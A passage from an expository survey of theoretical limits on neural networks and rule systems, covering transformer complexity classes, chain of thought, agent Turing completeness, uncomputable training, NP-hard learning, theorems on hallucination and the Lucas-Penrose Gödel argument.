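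The stack encoding shows how this is possible. Number all programs, let hᵢ be 1 if program i halts on its own text and 0 if it does not, and define a single weight

w = (2h₁ + 1)/4 + (2h₂ + 1)/4² + (2h₃ + 1)/4³ + …

To decide whether program i halts, the network copies w into a unit, pops i − 1 symbols and reads the top one. The same method works for any yes-or-no question, but there are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits, so reading the right digit can take exponential time. In polynomial time the network can reach only polynomially many digits. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that networks limited in this way have the same power as non-uniform circuits, which are families with a separate circuit for each input length and do not require an algorithm that generates the circuits.

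The logician Martin Davis objected that such networks output only what someone has put into them, because the uncomputable output comes from the uncomputable weights. The example supports him, since the network only looks up digits. A rule-based program would gain the same power from an infinite database of every program that halts. The 1994 mathematics is sound, but it doesn't give networks an advantage over rule-based programs.

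Physical noise removes the extra power. Each further symbol read from a unit's value requires noise four times smaller, so if the value is uncertain by one part in a million, only about the first ten symbols are readable (4¹⁰ is about a million). Even without noise, a run of T steps depends only on a number of digits proportional to T, because each step enlarges an error by at most a constant factor. An ordinary computer with those digits could reproduce the run. The network would surpass Turing machines only over infinitely many ever longer runs, which no experiment could confirm. Training on a digital computer cannot produce such a weight either.

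### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. The weights depend on scores for how well two positions match. Softmax attention, which is used in practice, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so every position gets some weight. Theorists often study hard attention instead. Unique hard attention uses only one position with the highest score, and averaging hard attention takes an equal average of all positions tied for the highest score.

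A recurrent network takes more steps on a longer input, but one pass through a transformer involves the same number of layers for ten tokens as for a million. For this reason Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of the field, measure transformers against circuits of constant depth. A circuit consists of logic gates connected without loops, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no questions that circuits can answer under three conditions:

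1. The depth stays the same for all input lengths n, and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with n.
2. The gates compute "not", "and", "or" or "majority", and all except "not" can take any number of inputs.
3. A simple algorithm can generate the circuit for each n, which rules out hidden answers like those in the weight w.

A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, so it is a threshold unit with equal weights. The smaller class AC⁰ has the same definition without majority gates. TC⁰ circuits can compute parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd), but AC⁰ circuits cannot. For each number k, a majority gate with some extra constant inputs can test whether the input has at least k ones. The input has exactly k ones if it passes the test for k and fails the test for k + 1, so an "or" gate over all odd values of k computes parity. The circuit grows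 with n, but its depth does not.

Researchers prove that a transformer stays within TC⁰ by replacing its arithmetic with circuits, one layer at a time. Averaging n numbers requires majority gates. The number of layers is constant, so the whole circuit has constant depth. The proof assumes that each number has a precision proportional to log n, about 20 bits for a million tokens. With a fixed number of bits, an equal weight of 1/n rounds to zero on long inputs, so the model can no longer average over all positions and can compute only functions in AC⁰.

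TC⁰ lies within the class P, but nobody has proved that it is smaller than P. A claim that one pass cannot solve some problem in P therefore often depends on an unproven assumption, as claims about NP-hard problems do. One example is tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles. The cups have 120 possible arrangements, so a finite automaton with 120 states can do it, as can a recurrent network with fixed precision or a short written program that updates one variable after each shuffle. A transformer with logarithmic precision can do it in one pass for inputs of every length only if TC⁰ is larger than most complexity theorists believe. But such a transformer can determine whether an input contains more 1s than 0s, which no finite automaton, and therefore no recurrent network with fixed precision, can do for inputs of every length.

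### What a chain of thought adds

A language model can write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This lets it make many passes, each with access to the results of earlier ones. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the known results on what models can compute this way, which depend on the length of the chain, the type of attention and the numerical precision.

| Length of chain for an input of length n | Attention | Precision | What the transformer can decide |
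|---|---|---|---|
| none | unique hard | any rational numbers | only questions in AC⁰ |
| none | softmax or averaging hard | constant | only questions in AC⁰ |
| none | softmax or averaging hard | proportional to log n | only questions in TC⁰ |
| proportional to log n | softmax | constant | only questions in AC⁰ |
| proportional to log n | softmax | proportional to log n | only questions in TC⁰ |
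| proportional to n | averaging hard | proportional to log n | only questions that take at most quadratic time |
| polynomial in n | averaging hard | proportional to log n | exactly the questions in P |
| unbounded | averaging hard | unlimited | everything a Turing machine can |
| unbounded | softmax | logarithmic | everything a Turing machine can |

A logarithmic chain adds so little because a circuit can try every possible chain at once. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about n¹⁵·⁶ possible chains of log₂ n tokens, which is a large number but polynomial in n. The circuit checks all of them in parallel, testing whether each token is the one the model would have written at that point. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit uses its answer. This method fails for chains of n tokens because the number of possible chains is exponential in n.

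With a long enough chain of thought, a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token for each step, which records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. It never stores the whole tape, so it has to work out which symbol the head is scanning. Suppose the machine starts on square 0, writes 1 and moves right, writes 0 and moves right, then writes 1 and moves left. The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is on square 1. The most recent step on that square was the second, which wrote 0, so the head is now scanning a 0. Attention can add up the moves and find the most recent step on the current square. If no earlier step visited that square, the symbol comes from the original input.

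### One fixed model for inputs of every length

A chain of thought gives a transformer memory that can grow, but the network that reads it stays the same. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that a single transformer with finite precision is not Turing complete, however long its chain of thought. In particular, it cannot correctly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length.

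A sum that starts with 1 and continues with k copies of "+1" equals k + 1, so the correct answer is different for every k. Transformers commonly mark the distance between two tokens with rotary position encoding, which rotates their vectors through angles proportional to the distance. If the computer stores these angles to a fixed number of decimal places, the pattern of rotations repeats after some number C of positions. Qiao and colleagues compare a very long sum with one that has C fewer copies of "+1".

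The extra copies in the longer sum have the same contents and relative angles as many earlier copies, so the attention mechanism gives them the same scores. When softmax exponentiates these scores, the results may round to zero, in which case the extra copies contribute nothing. Otherwise each result is at least 10^(−q). More than 10^(2q) earlier copies produce the same number, so the total exceeds 10^q, the largest number the format can represent, and becomes infinite. Dividing by infinity turns every attention weight into 0. In both cases, the layer's output is the same for the two sums. The same argument applies to each subsequent layer and then to each generated token, so the transformer gives both sums the same answer. The correct answers differ by C, so the transformer gets at least one sum wrong.

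The overflow step relies on an idealised number format. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, a long sum of small terms usually stops growing before it overflows, because adding another term no longer changes the rounded total. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, assume floating-point rounding and find a similar limit for transformers without position encodings. Such a model accepts or rejects an input based only on how often each token occurs, counted up to a fixed maximum. It can check whether a text contains exactly five *a*s, but not whether it contains more *a*s than *b*s. If the model never stops generating, its output eventually repeats a loop in which no token occurs twice.

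Unlimited precision removes the rounding but leaves another obstacle. Qiao and colleagues prove that if someone changes one token of an input of length n, other than the last, the scores for the next token change by at most

C_F × (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹ / n

where L is the number of layers and C_F is a constant for the particular transformer. Softmax spreads its weight over all positions, and since the scores are bounded, no position can get more than a constant multiple of 1/n. Each further layer can add a logarithmic factor. Leaving out the constant, the bound for two layers is about 0.007 at 1,000 tokens and 0.000014 at a million. But changing a single digit can change the answer to a sum. If the score of the correct token must exceed all others by a fixed margin, the transformer fails on inputs that are long enough.

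Without the margin, Qiao and colleagues show only that random training has probability zero of producing a correct transformer. They assume that training yields a continuous distribution over real-valued weights and that the model may use only a limited number of different chains for each input. They acknowledge that this last theorem does not apply to actual weights, because those have finitely many possible values.

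### Why the proofs do not contradict each other

Several other papers prove that transformers with a chain of thought are Turing complete. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) compares the assumptions of these proofs. In each proof, something besides the chain grows with the computation. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's 2024 construction keeps the weights fixed, but it uses averaging hard attention and its precision grows with the logarithm of the running time. Qian Li and Yuyi Wang's 2026 construction keeps size and precision constant, but its position encoding depends on how much memory the simulated machine may use.

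Hongjian Jiang and colleagues (2026) use softmax attention, fixed weights, and precision that is logarithmic in the length of the chain. Their transformer simulates a machine that stores all its data in counters, so the chain can be exponentially longer than the original computation, in which case the precision grows in proportion to the number of steps simulated. Qiao and colleagues list this proof among those that need a different transformer for each input length, while Brösamle and Eckstein describe it as a single transformer. They disagree about whether a model whose precision grows still counts as the same model.

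Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction uses softmax attention and very low precision, and the number of layers and their width grow with the logarithm of the running time. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format would be enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. So for any length that could occur in practice, some transformer of moderate size can carry out the computation, although no single finite-precision transformer can do so for all lengths.

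They also trained small transformers to imitate a search algorithm on Sudoku puzzles, to test whether depth or precision matters more. Models with six layers did badly on the puzzles with the longest chains, of up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers solved the problem, while going from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. The evidence comes from one task, but it fits their theory better than theories that rely on growing precision.

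In another version, the model regularly writes a summary of the current state of the search and continues from the summary alone, so the context has to hold only the information still in use. A 12-layer model of this kind, trained on puzzles with chains of up to 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, each of which took between one and nine million tokens.

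### Agents with an external memory

Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that a language model with an added memory is computationally universal. Qiao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for agents whose transformers have finite precision. Each cycle of their agent has four steps:

1. A transformer decides from the contents of the memory whether to stop.
2. If it does not stop, a tool copies a short piece of the memory around the current position.
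3. A transformer reads this piece and writes a replacement.
4. A tool puts the replacement back into the memory.

To simulate a Turing machine, the agent stores the tape as a string, with a marker for the machine's state just before the scanned symbol. Suppose the memory contains 1 0 [state 2] 1 1, and the machine's rule for reading a 1 in state 2 is to write 0, move right and enter state 1. The tool copies 0 [state 2] 1, the transformer replaces it with 0 0 [state 1], and the memory becomes 1 0 0 [state 1] 1. The tools only search for and replace text, and they are the same for every Turing machine. A single transformer can make both the decision and the replacement. If the machine halts after t steps, the agent needs at most t + 1 cycles.

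The transformer that writes the replacement processes only a short piece of text, so long inputs cause it no difficulty. The transformer that checks whether to stop only has to detect the marker for the halting state. The memory provides unlimited storage, and the loop allows unlimited repetition. A real agent has a finite disk, so it is Turing complete only in the sense that a laptop is.

Qiao and colleagues also compared agents with single models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions containing 1 to 30 operators, using Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM4.5-air. The single model had to solve the whole expression in one response. In the agent, the same model chose one operator, calculated the result and wrote it back to memory, repeating this until only a number remained. At 30 operators, the agents were more accurate by 23, 18 and 35 percentage points respectively. On short expressions they sometimes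 did no better than the single model, or did worse, because every extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

| GLM4.5-air, 1,300 expressions | Single model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.92% | 83.38% |
| Mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
| Cut-off or badly formatted outputs | 11 | 90 |

The experiment supports the practical advice to split long calculations into small steps, but it is weak evidence for the theorem. Thirty operators is a short input, and the theorem concerns inputs with no limit on length. The agents could also generate more tokens. A single model was limited to 1,024 in total, while an agent could generate 512 in each of its calls, and an expression with 30 operators takes about 60 calls.

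### The same levels in rule systems

A finite table of if-then rules could replace the transformer in the agent construction, and the agent would still be Turing complete. That table would be the Turing machine's own rule table. McCulloch and Pitts noted in 1943 that their neural nets, if given a tape, can compute the same things as Turing machines.

Rule systems without a tape also vary in power, and logicians have matched the main levels to the same complexity classes that describe transformers, in results that Kolaitis and Sengupta summarise. First-order logic with a predicate for reading the binary digits of numbers expresses exactly the questions in AC⁰. Adding a quantifier that means "for most" gives TC⁰. Adding recursive definitions to first-order logic instead gives P, if the data come in a fixed order. If-then rules that never refer to themselves stay within first-order logic. Datalog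 rules that refer to themselves are recursive definitions, and Datalog with negation can express everything in P on ordered data.

| Resources | Rule systems | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of stages for inputs of any length | if-then rules without recursion | one pass through a transformer |
| Fixed memory, one step for each input symbol | a finite table of states | a recurrent network with fixed precision |
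| A polynomial number of steps | Datalog with negation, on ordered data | a transformer with a polynomial chain of thought and logarithmic precision |
| Unlimited steps and memory | Prolog | a recurrent network with unlimited precision; an agent with unlimited memory |

The systems in a row are not always exactly equal in power. A transformer with logarithmic precision can count in a single pass, while plain if-then rules need a special quantifier to count. But the same kinds of question become answerable at each level. Without recursion, a programmer can write one rule for parents, another for grandparents and so on, but no finite set of such rules covers ancestors at every distance. A transformer that reads a list of parents and children has a similar limit, because it has a fixed number of layers in which to follow the links. Unless TC⁰ is larger than most researchers believe, one pass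 is not enough for family trees of every size. Datalog solves the problem with two ancestor rules, one of them recursive, and a transformer can solve it with a chain of thought that follows the links one at a time.

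## Limits that come from learning

A proof that a network can compute some function shows only that suitable weights exist. In the previous section's constructions, designers worked out the weights from a rule table they already had, whereas a training procedure has to find suitable weights from data.

If a network stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, trying every setting would eventually find the best weights, but it would take far too long to be practical. If the data are real numbers that a program can only approximate, there may be no procedure that finds the best weights, however long it runs.

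### Weights that exist but that no algorithm can find

In *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) proved a theorem of this kind for a problem in medical imaging. A scanner measures an image x through a matrix A, giving data y = Ax plus noise. There are fewer measurements than pixels, so many images fit the same data. Basis pursuit, a standard method, chooses an image that fits the data and whose entries have the smallest total absolute value, which favours images with many zeros. LASSO, a related method, balances the fit against this total. Colbrook and colleagues asked whether an algorithm can train a network to produce such solutions from the measurements.

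The algorithm never receives A or y exactly. It can obtain approximations with an error of at most 2⁻ⁿ for any n it chooses, and these approximations are its training data. A case with two unknowns and no noise shows why this matters:

minimise |x₁| + |x₂| subject to a·x₁ + x₂ = 1

If a is slightly above 1, the best solution is (1/a, 0), which is close to (1, 0). If a is slightly below 1, the best solution is (0, 1). If a is exactly 1, any two non-negative numbers that add up to 1 will do. For every a there is a trivial network that outputs a correct solution. But suppose that every approximation of a that the algorithm receives is exactly 1. The algorithm must eventually stop and produce a network, and a could still be slightly above or below 1 when it does. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are about 1.4 apart, so whatever the network outputs is at least about 0.7 away from one of them. Choosing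 between the two at random with equal probability gives a good answer half the time, and no method can guarantee a higher success rate.

The algorithm lacks information about a, so extra computing power would not help. The preprint of *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* notes that the theorem holds even for machines that can solve the halting problem.

Two changes to the example produce the other parts of the theorem. Replacing the 1 on the right-hand side with a smaller number shrinks the jump between the two solutions, so the difficulty starts at a later digit. Excluding the case a = 1 makes the problem solvable, because better approximations will eventually show on which side of 1 the number lies, but nobody can say in advance how many the algorithm will need. Colbrook and colleagues prove that for any whole numbers K, at least 3, and L, at least 1, some class of problems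 has suitable networks and combines all of the following:

| Accuracy required | What training algorithms can achieve on the whole class |
|---|---|
| K correct digits | no algorithm succeeds, and no randomised one succeeds with a guaranteed probability above 1/2 |
| K − 1 correct digits | some algorithm succeeds, but the amount of data it may need has no limit |
| K − 2 correct digits | some algorithm succeeds with only L training samples |

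Standard condition numbers, which measure how strongly small input errors affect a solution, are at most 1 throughout the class, so they do not indicate the difficulty.

The lost digits may not matter in practice. In a numerical example from Colbrook's lecture slides, *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, two kinds of network trained on 8,000 samples had errors of about 0.30 and 0.26 on a problem class built for K = 1. On a class built for K = 6, the errors were about 0.000003 and 0.0000015. More precise inputs did not noticeably reduce the errors in either case. An error of 0.000003 still falls short of six-digit accuracy, but a radiologist would not see it.

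The theorem shows that difficult classes exist, but not whether recognising faces or translating text belongs to one, or how often a difficult case would come up. The same paper gives conditions on the matrix A under which an algorithm can construct stable and accurate networks. Roughly, clearly different sparse images must produce noticeably different measurements. The error of these networks shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, down to a floor set by the noise and by how far the image is from sparse.

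Colbrook and colleagues consider these conditions typical of magnetic resonance imaging, so their theorem is a poor explanation for the failures of AUTOMAP, an image-reconstruction network whose output became badly deformed after tiny changes to its input. They constructed a stable network for the same image and measurements, so the fault must lie in AUTOMAP's design or training. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) offers one possible reason. For many simple classification problems, any training procedure with an architecture fixed in advance gives inaccurate or unstable networks, although accurate and stable ones exist. In their summary for a general audience, *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI* (2022), Colbrook and colleagues correctly state that stable and accurate AI sometimes exists when no algorithm can train it, but they leave out the dependence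 on the number of digits, which makes the result sound broader than it is.

### Classical algorithms on the same problems

The example with *a* does not depend on the output being a network. A handwritten solver that returned x₁ and x₂ directly would have to make the same choice with the same information. *The extended Smale's 9th problem* (2021) proves digit thresholds of this kind for basis pursuit, LASSO and the classical optimisation problem of linear programming. These thresholds hold for any algorithm. *When can you trust feature selection?* (2023) defines an algorithm for LASSO just as broadly, as anything that returns an answer after reading finitely many approximations of the input.

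*Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization* (2023) describes the general pattern, in which no algorithm can compute a solution with an error below some threshold, though a less accurate solution may be quick to compute. Unlike most results on the hardness of approximation, this one does not in general assume that P and NP differ.

Classical methods and neural networks also succeed under similar conditions. The stable networks of Colbrook and colleagues are a classical iterative method unrolled into layers that carry out its successive steps. They work under assumptions like those that make the classical method accurate.

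### Classification near a boundary

A written rule as simple as "approve if x is greater than 1" has a similar problem if x is a real number. If the digits of x arrive one at a time as 1.000…, no finite number of them shows whether x is greater than 1. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can classify real inputs correctly in every case if two of the classes come arbitrarily close to each other. The paper concludes that deep learning cannot avoid this limit because it comes from the problem itself.

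A gap between the classes removes the difficulty. If one class contains the numbers between 0 and 1 and the other contains those between 2 and 3, a program only has to compare x with 1.5. But if the program must also recognise inputs that belong to neither class, the new category fills the gap, and the task becomes uncomputable again.

Boche and colleagues infer that in certain situations digital systems cannot detect when they have failed and need to ask a person for help. They consider an "exit flag", an algorithm that marks each input according to whether the system's answer is accurate enough. For inputs from a continuous range, an exact flag can exist only if some algorithm could compute the right answers to that accuracy.

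This inference holds only for a flag that catches every error and never raises a false alarm. A cautious system can measure x to within 0.001, answer if the measurement is more than 0.001 away from 1, and otherwise ask for help. It sometimes asks for help when a more precise measurement would have let it answer, but it never gives a wrong answer, which is good enough for many safety purposes.

Boche and colleagues also show that when a network with real-valued weights generates the training data, no algorithm can recover its exact function in every case from a fixed number of samples, even if someone chooses the most helpful samples. But if small errors are acceptable, an algorithm can always find a network that matches the training data. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can always approximate the weights that minimise the training error of a simple shallow network.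 This result applies to the weights, not the outputs, and networks with very different weights can behave almost identically.

Most of these obstacles disappear when every number is a whole number or a fraction with a fixed number of digits, as on a digital computer. If a network with such weights produced the training data, a program can try all possible weights until it finds a set that fits the data exactly. Any classifier on a bounded range of such inputs is also computable, because the range contains only finitely many inputs. But rounding can change the problem. Boche and colleagues prove that if the original continuous problem is uncomputable, no algorithm can determine for every input whether the rounded version gives nearly the right answer.

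### Small networks and small trees

Searching through all possible weights is hopeless in practice, so it matters whether a faster method exists. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network of three threshold units, two that read the inputs and a third that combines their outputs. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make this network fit a given list of labelled examples.

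The proof turns another NP-complete problem into a training set. Suppose that people who serve on various committees have to sit in two rooms, and no committee may sit entirely in one room. The network has one input for each person, and the examples require it to:

- approve when nobody is present
- refuse when exactly one person is present, whoever it is
- approve when the members of one committee are present and nobody else is

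A few extra inputs and examples ensure that the third unit approves only if both of the others fire. Those two must fire when nobody is present, so their thresholds are negative. The network refuses each person alone, so at least one of the two gives that person a weight no higher than its threshold, and that unit determines the person's room. If all the members of a committee were in the same room, their weights would add up to no more than that unit's threshold, because the threshold is negative. The unit would not fire and the network would refuse the committee, contrary to the examples. Any weights that fit the examples therefore give a valid seating plan. Any valid plan also gives weights that fit, so a fast training method would solve the seating problem quickly.

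Rivest and Laurent Hyafil had already proved a comparable result in 1976 for a symbolic model, the decision tree that identifies objects by yes-or-no tests. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether some tree can identify every object with an average number of tests below a given bound.

Both results depend on a limit on the model's size. Without that limit, a program can quickly build a tree with a separate branch for each example, or a network with a separate hidden unit for each approved example. Either will fit any consistent data, though it may predict new cases badly.

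Written rules behave in the same way. The approval rule "(A and B) or C" consists of two alternatives. Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved in 1988 that finding a rule with two such alternatives that fits a list of examples is NP-hard. But the same rule can take another form:

(A or C) and (B or C)

A rule of this form is easy to find. The program starts with every possible "or" of at most two conditions and deletes each one that is false in some approved example. It then joins the rest with "and". This form can express every two-alternative rule and many others, so the program searches a larger class of models, but the search is easier than one limited to two-alternative rules.

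The difficulty therefore comes from searching for a small model that fits examples, whether the model is a network, a tree or a set of rules. An official who writes down an agreed policy does not have to do this search, but one who had to reconstruct the shortest policy that fits past decisions would face the same problem as the learning program.

### A learning problem that set theory cannot settle

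*Learnability can be undecidable*, by Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2019), describes a learning problem for which the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether a solution exists. A learner sees random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn from an unknown distribution that gives all its probability to finitely many numbers. The learner does not know which numbers these are or how many there are. It must name a finite set that contains nearly all the probability, using a number of samples that depends only on the accuracy and confidence required.

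If the samples were whole numbers, the learner could take the largest one it had seen and name every whole number up to it. After enough samples, a larger one would be unlikely to appear. This method needs an order in which every number has only finitely many predecessors, and there are too many numbers between 0 and 1 for such an order to exist. A more elaborate version works if at most finitely many sizes of infinity lie between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers, and no method works otherwise. The standard axioms, if consistent, do not determine which is the case.

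The "learner" in this theorem is any mathematical function from samples to finite sets, whether or not a program can compute it, so the theorem does not distinguish between networks and rules. It also has no consequence for the numbers that computers store. There are only finitely many 64-bit numbers, so a learner can return the set of all of them, which contains all the probability.

### Whether human-like behaviour is intractable to learn

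In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that no one can feasibly build human-like AI by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can sample situations paired with human responses. She has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that responds appropriately slightly more often than chance. Her method may use randomness and needs to succeed only some of the time.

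The proof starts from a known intractable problem. Given strings labelled 0 or 1, the task is to determine whether some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. If Dr Ingenia had a method that worked on such data, she could apply it and test the resulting program on fresh samples. Success above chance would show that a short predictor exists, so her method would solve the intractable problem.

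Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that this argument assumes a method must work on any data a fast program can generate, when Dr Ingenia only needs one that works on human behaviour. The proof uses no fact about human behaviour, so the same reasoning would show that networks cannot learn to label ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, though they did so in 2012. It would even show that no program can learn to tell images with an average brightness below 128 from brighter ones.

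Guerzhoy also considers how one might repair the proof. People can follow algorithms, including methods of encryption whose results nobody can predict without the key, so some human behaviour may be impossible to learn. But a system that cannot predict messages encrypted with a secret key does not fail to be human-like in an interesting way. When people carry out long algorithms, they usually write down the intermediate steps, and data that included those steps might make learning easier. A successful proof would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that interesting parts of it are hard to learn.

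The objection is correct, and it leaves the original claim unproven. Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is feasible to learn. A report on the Dutch website Neerlandistiek (2024) describes van Rooij's theorem more cautiously, as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Practical learning methods always make such assumptions. Convolutional networks, for example, suit photographs because they detect the same local patterns in every part of an image.

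The theorem does not restrict the form of the program that Dr Ingenia finds, so it covers rule systems learned from samples as well as networks. It does not describe the situation of a programmer who already knows a good deal about people, or of a learning method with well-chosen assumptions.

### Hallucination as a consequence of computability

A language model hallucinates when it presents a false statement as fact. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argue by diagonalisation that every computable model must hallucinate. They list the models and the questions, and define the correct answer to the nth question as one that none of the first n models gives. The fifth model, for example, is then wrong about the fifth question and all later ones.

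The argument doesn't involve training, so it applies equally to rule bases. It also doesn't show how often a model is wrong about capital cities, because the correct answers in the proof are defined only to contradict the models. As with output filters, infinitely many errors can still be very rare. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point for language models.

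Under this definition, "I don't know" is wrong whenever it differs from the designated answer, so a rule base that abstains still counts as hallucinating. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, uses a more natural definition, in which a system always halts and answers "yes", "no" or "abstain", and only a wrong "yes" or "no" is a hallucination. A system that always abstains then never hallucinates, so the question becomes how many correct answers a system can give without making errors.

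Imamura's main example uses a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic, which prove some statements, refute others, and leave the rest open. No program that always halts can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may give any answer to the open ones. A program that searches for proofs without a time limit would answer every provable and refutable statement correctly, but it would run forever on the open ones. With a time limit, it always halts and never gives a wrong answer, but it abstains when the shortest proof is too long to find in time.

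Imamura's result explicitly covers neural, symbolic and hybrid systems. In an undecidable domain, a rule base can avoid hallucination by abstaining, but it must then abstain on infinitely many questions that the axioms settle. If there were only finitely many, a list of answers could cover them. In a decidable domain, such as arithmetic without multiplication, a program can answer everything correctly. Imamura claims no new theorem of computability theory, and the result does not measure how often deployed models hallucinate.

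### Hallucination as a consequence of generalising from samples

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, 2024) gives a statistical argument about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training data appear there only once. A rule from Alan Turing and I. J. Good then estimates a 20% chance that the next birthday statement will be new. A calibrated model's probabilities match real frequencies, so it must assign about 20% of its probability to birthday statements it has not seen. The model cannot distinguish the true ones, and all but one of the possible dates for each person are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

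This limit comes from missing information and from the requirement to imitate the distribution of the data. A table of known birthdays that returns "I don't know" for everyone else avoids this limit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system that answers questions using a database and a calculator and declines all others. That system never hallucinates, but it is not a calibrated model of text. A rule-based system that guessed the missing birthdays would be wrong about as often as a neural network that did the same.

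Trained models can also abstain, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. If a correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, more than abstaining would. If a wrong answer scores minus three instead, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

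*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) extends the theory to systems that learn a language from examples. A generator sees more and more strings from an unknown language in a known collection and has to produce new strings of that language. For some collections, the generator must make infinitely many errors, though their share of its output can shrink to zero. For at least one collection, no generator can guarantee an error rate below 99%, or below any other fixed level under 100%.

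Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that error-free generation is eventually possible for any collection of languages that can be put in a numbered list. All the languages that programs can recognise fit into such a list, because programs can be numbered. Any collection for which error-free generation is impossible must therefore include languages that no program can recognise, and it is hard to see why a practical system would have to allow for those.

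*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) links hallucination to limited memory through membership testing, the problem of deciding whether an item belongs to a stored set. Suppose a system must accept every fact in a set that is tiny compared with the number of possible statements, and may wrongly accept a fraction ε of the others. The system then needs at least about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact, a classical bound that comes to 6.6 bits for an error rate of 1% and 20 bits for one in a million. The bound applies both to a network that learned the facts from text and to a table that someone typed in and then compressed.

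## Gödel's theorem and the claim that no machine equals a mind

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits machines but not people, so the human mind cannot be a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books and applied it explicitly to machines that learn. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a person, even in principle.

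### The incompleteness theorem

A formal system consists of a precise language, some axioms, and rules for deriving further sentences from them. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, covers every formal system F that meets three conditions:

- F is consistent, so it never proves both a sentence and its negation.
- A program can list F's axioms.
- F can prove basic facts about the addition and multiplication of whole numbers.

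For every such system there is a true sentence about whole numbers that the system cannot prove.

Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a number, which turns "this sentence has a proof in F" into a statement about numbers. He then constructed a sentence G that is equivalent, within F, to "G has no proof in F". If F proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation. That is equivalent to the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G, and since that is what G states, G is true.

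The theorem fails if any of its conditions is missing. In standard logic, an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including G. A system that takes all the truths of arithmetic as its axioms is complete, but no program can list those axioms. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has a complete set of axioms.

G can also be read as the statement that a particular program never halts. The program goes through all the proofs in F, one after another, and halts if it finds a proof of G. Penrose's arguments concern statements that a program never halts, which are called non-halting statements below.

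The formal systems that mathematicians normally use can carry out Gödel's reasoning themselves. Such a system F proves the sentence "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and most replies to Lucas and Penrose rely on it.

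### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons as follows:

1. Every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that it cannot produce as true.
3. We can see that this formula is true.
4. So no machine is a complete or adequate model of the mind.

Turing's halting theorem is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies to machines directly. In a retrospect on *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explained that he chose Gödel's theorem instead because it supplies a true sentence that the machine cannot prove.

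The first premise holds for neural networks as well as for rule bases, at least in the sense that both are programs. Lucas accepted that people might one day create something with a mind of its own, but he would not have called it a machine. A network on a digital computer remains a program however complicated it becomes, so his argument applies to it.

The third premise is the weak one. Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that a person can prove only the conditional, "if F is consistent, then G is true", and F can prove that too. To assert G itself, the person must also know that F is consistent. That may be a reasonable claim for a short list of familiar axioms, but nobody knows how to establish it for a system as complex as a human brain.

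Paul Benacerraf showed in 1967 that the argument establishes only that a person cannot be a machine whose program that person both knows and can prove to be consistent. People could still be machines if they don't know which machines they are, or if they know but cannot prove that those machines are consistent.

### Penrose and knowable soundness

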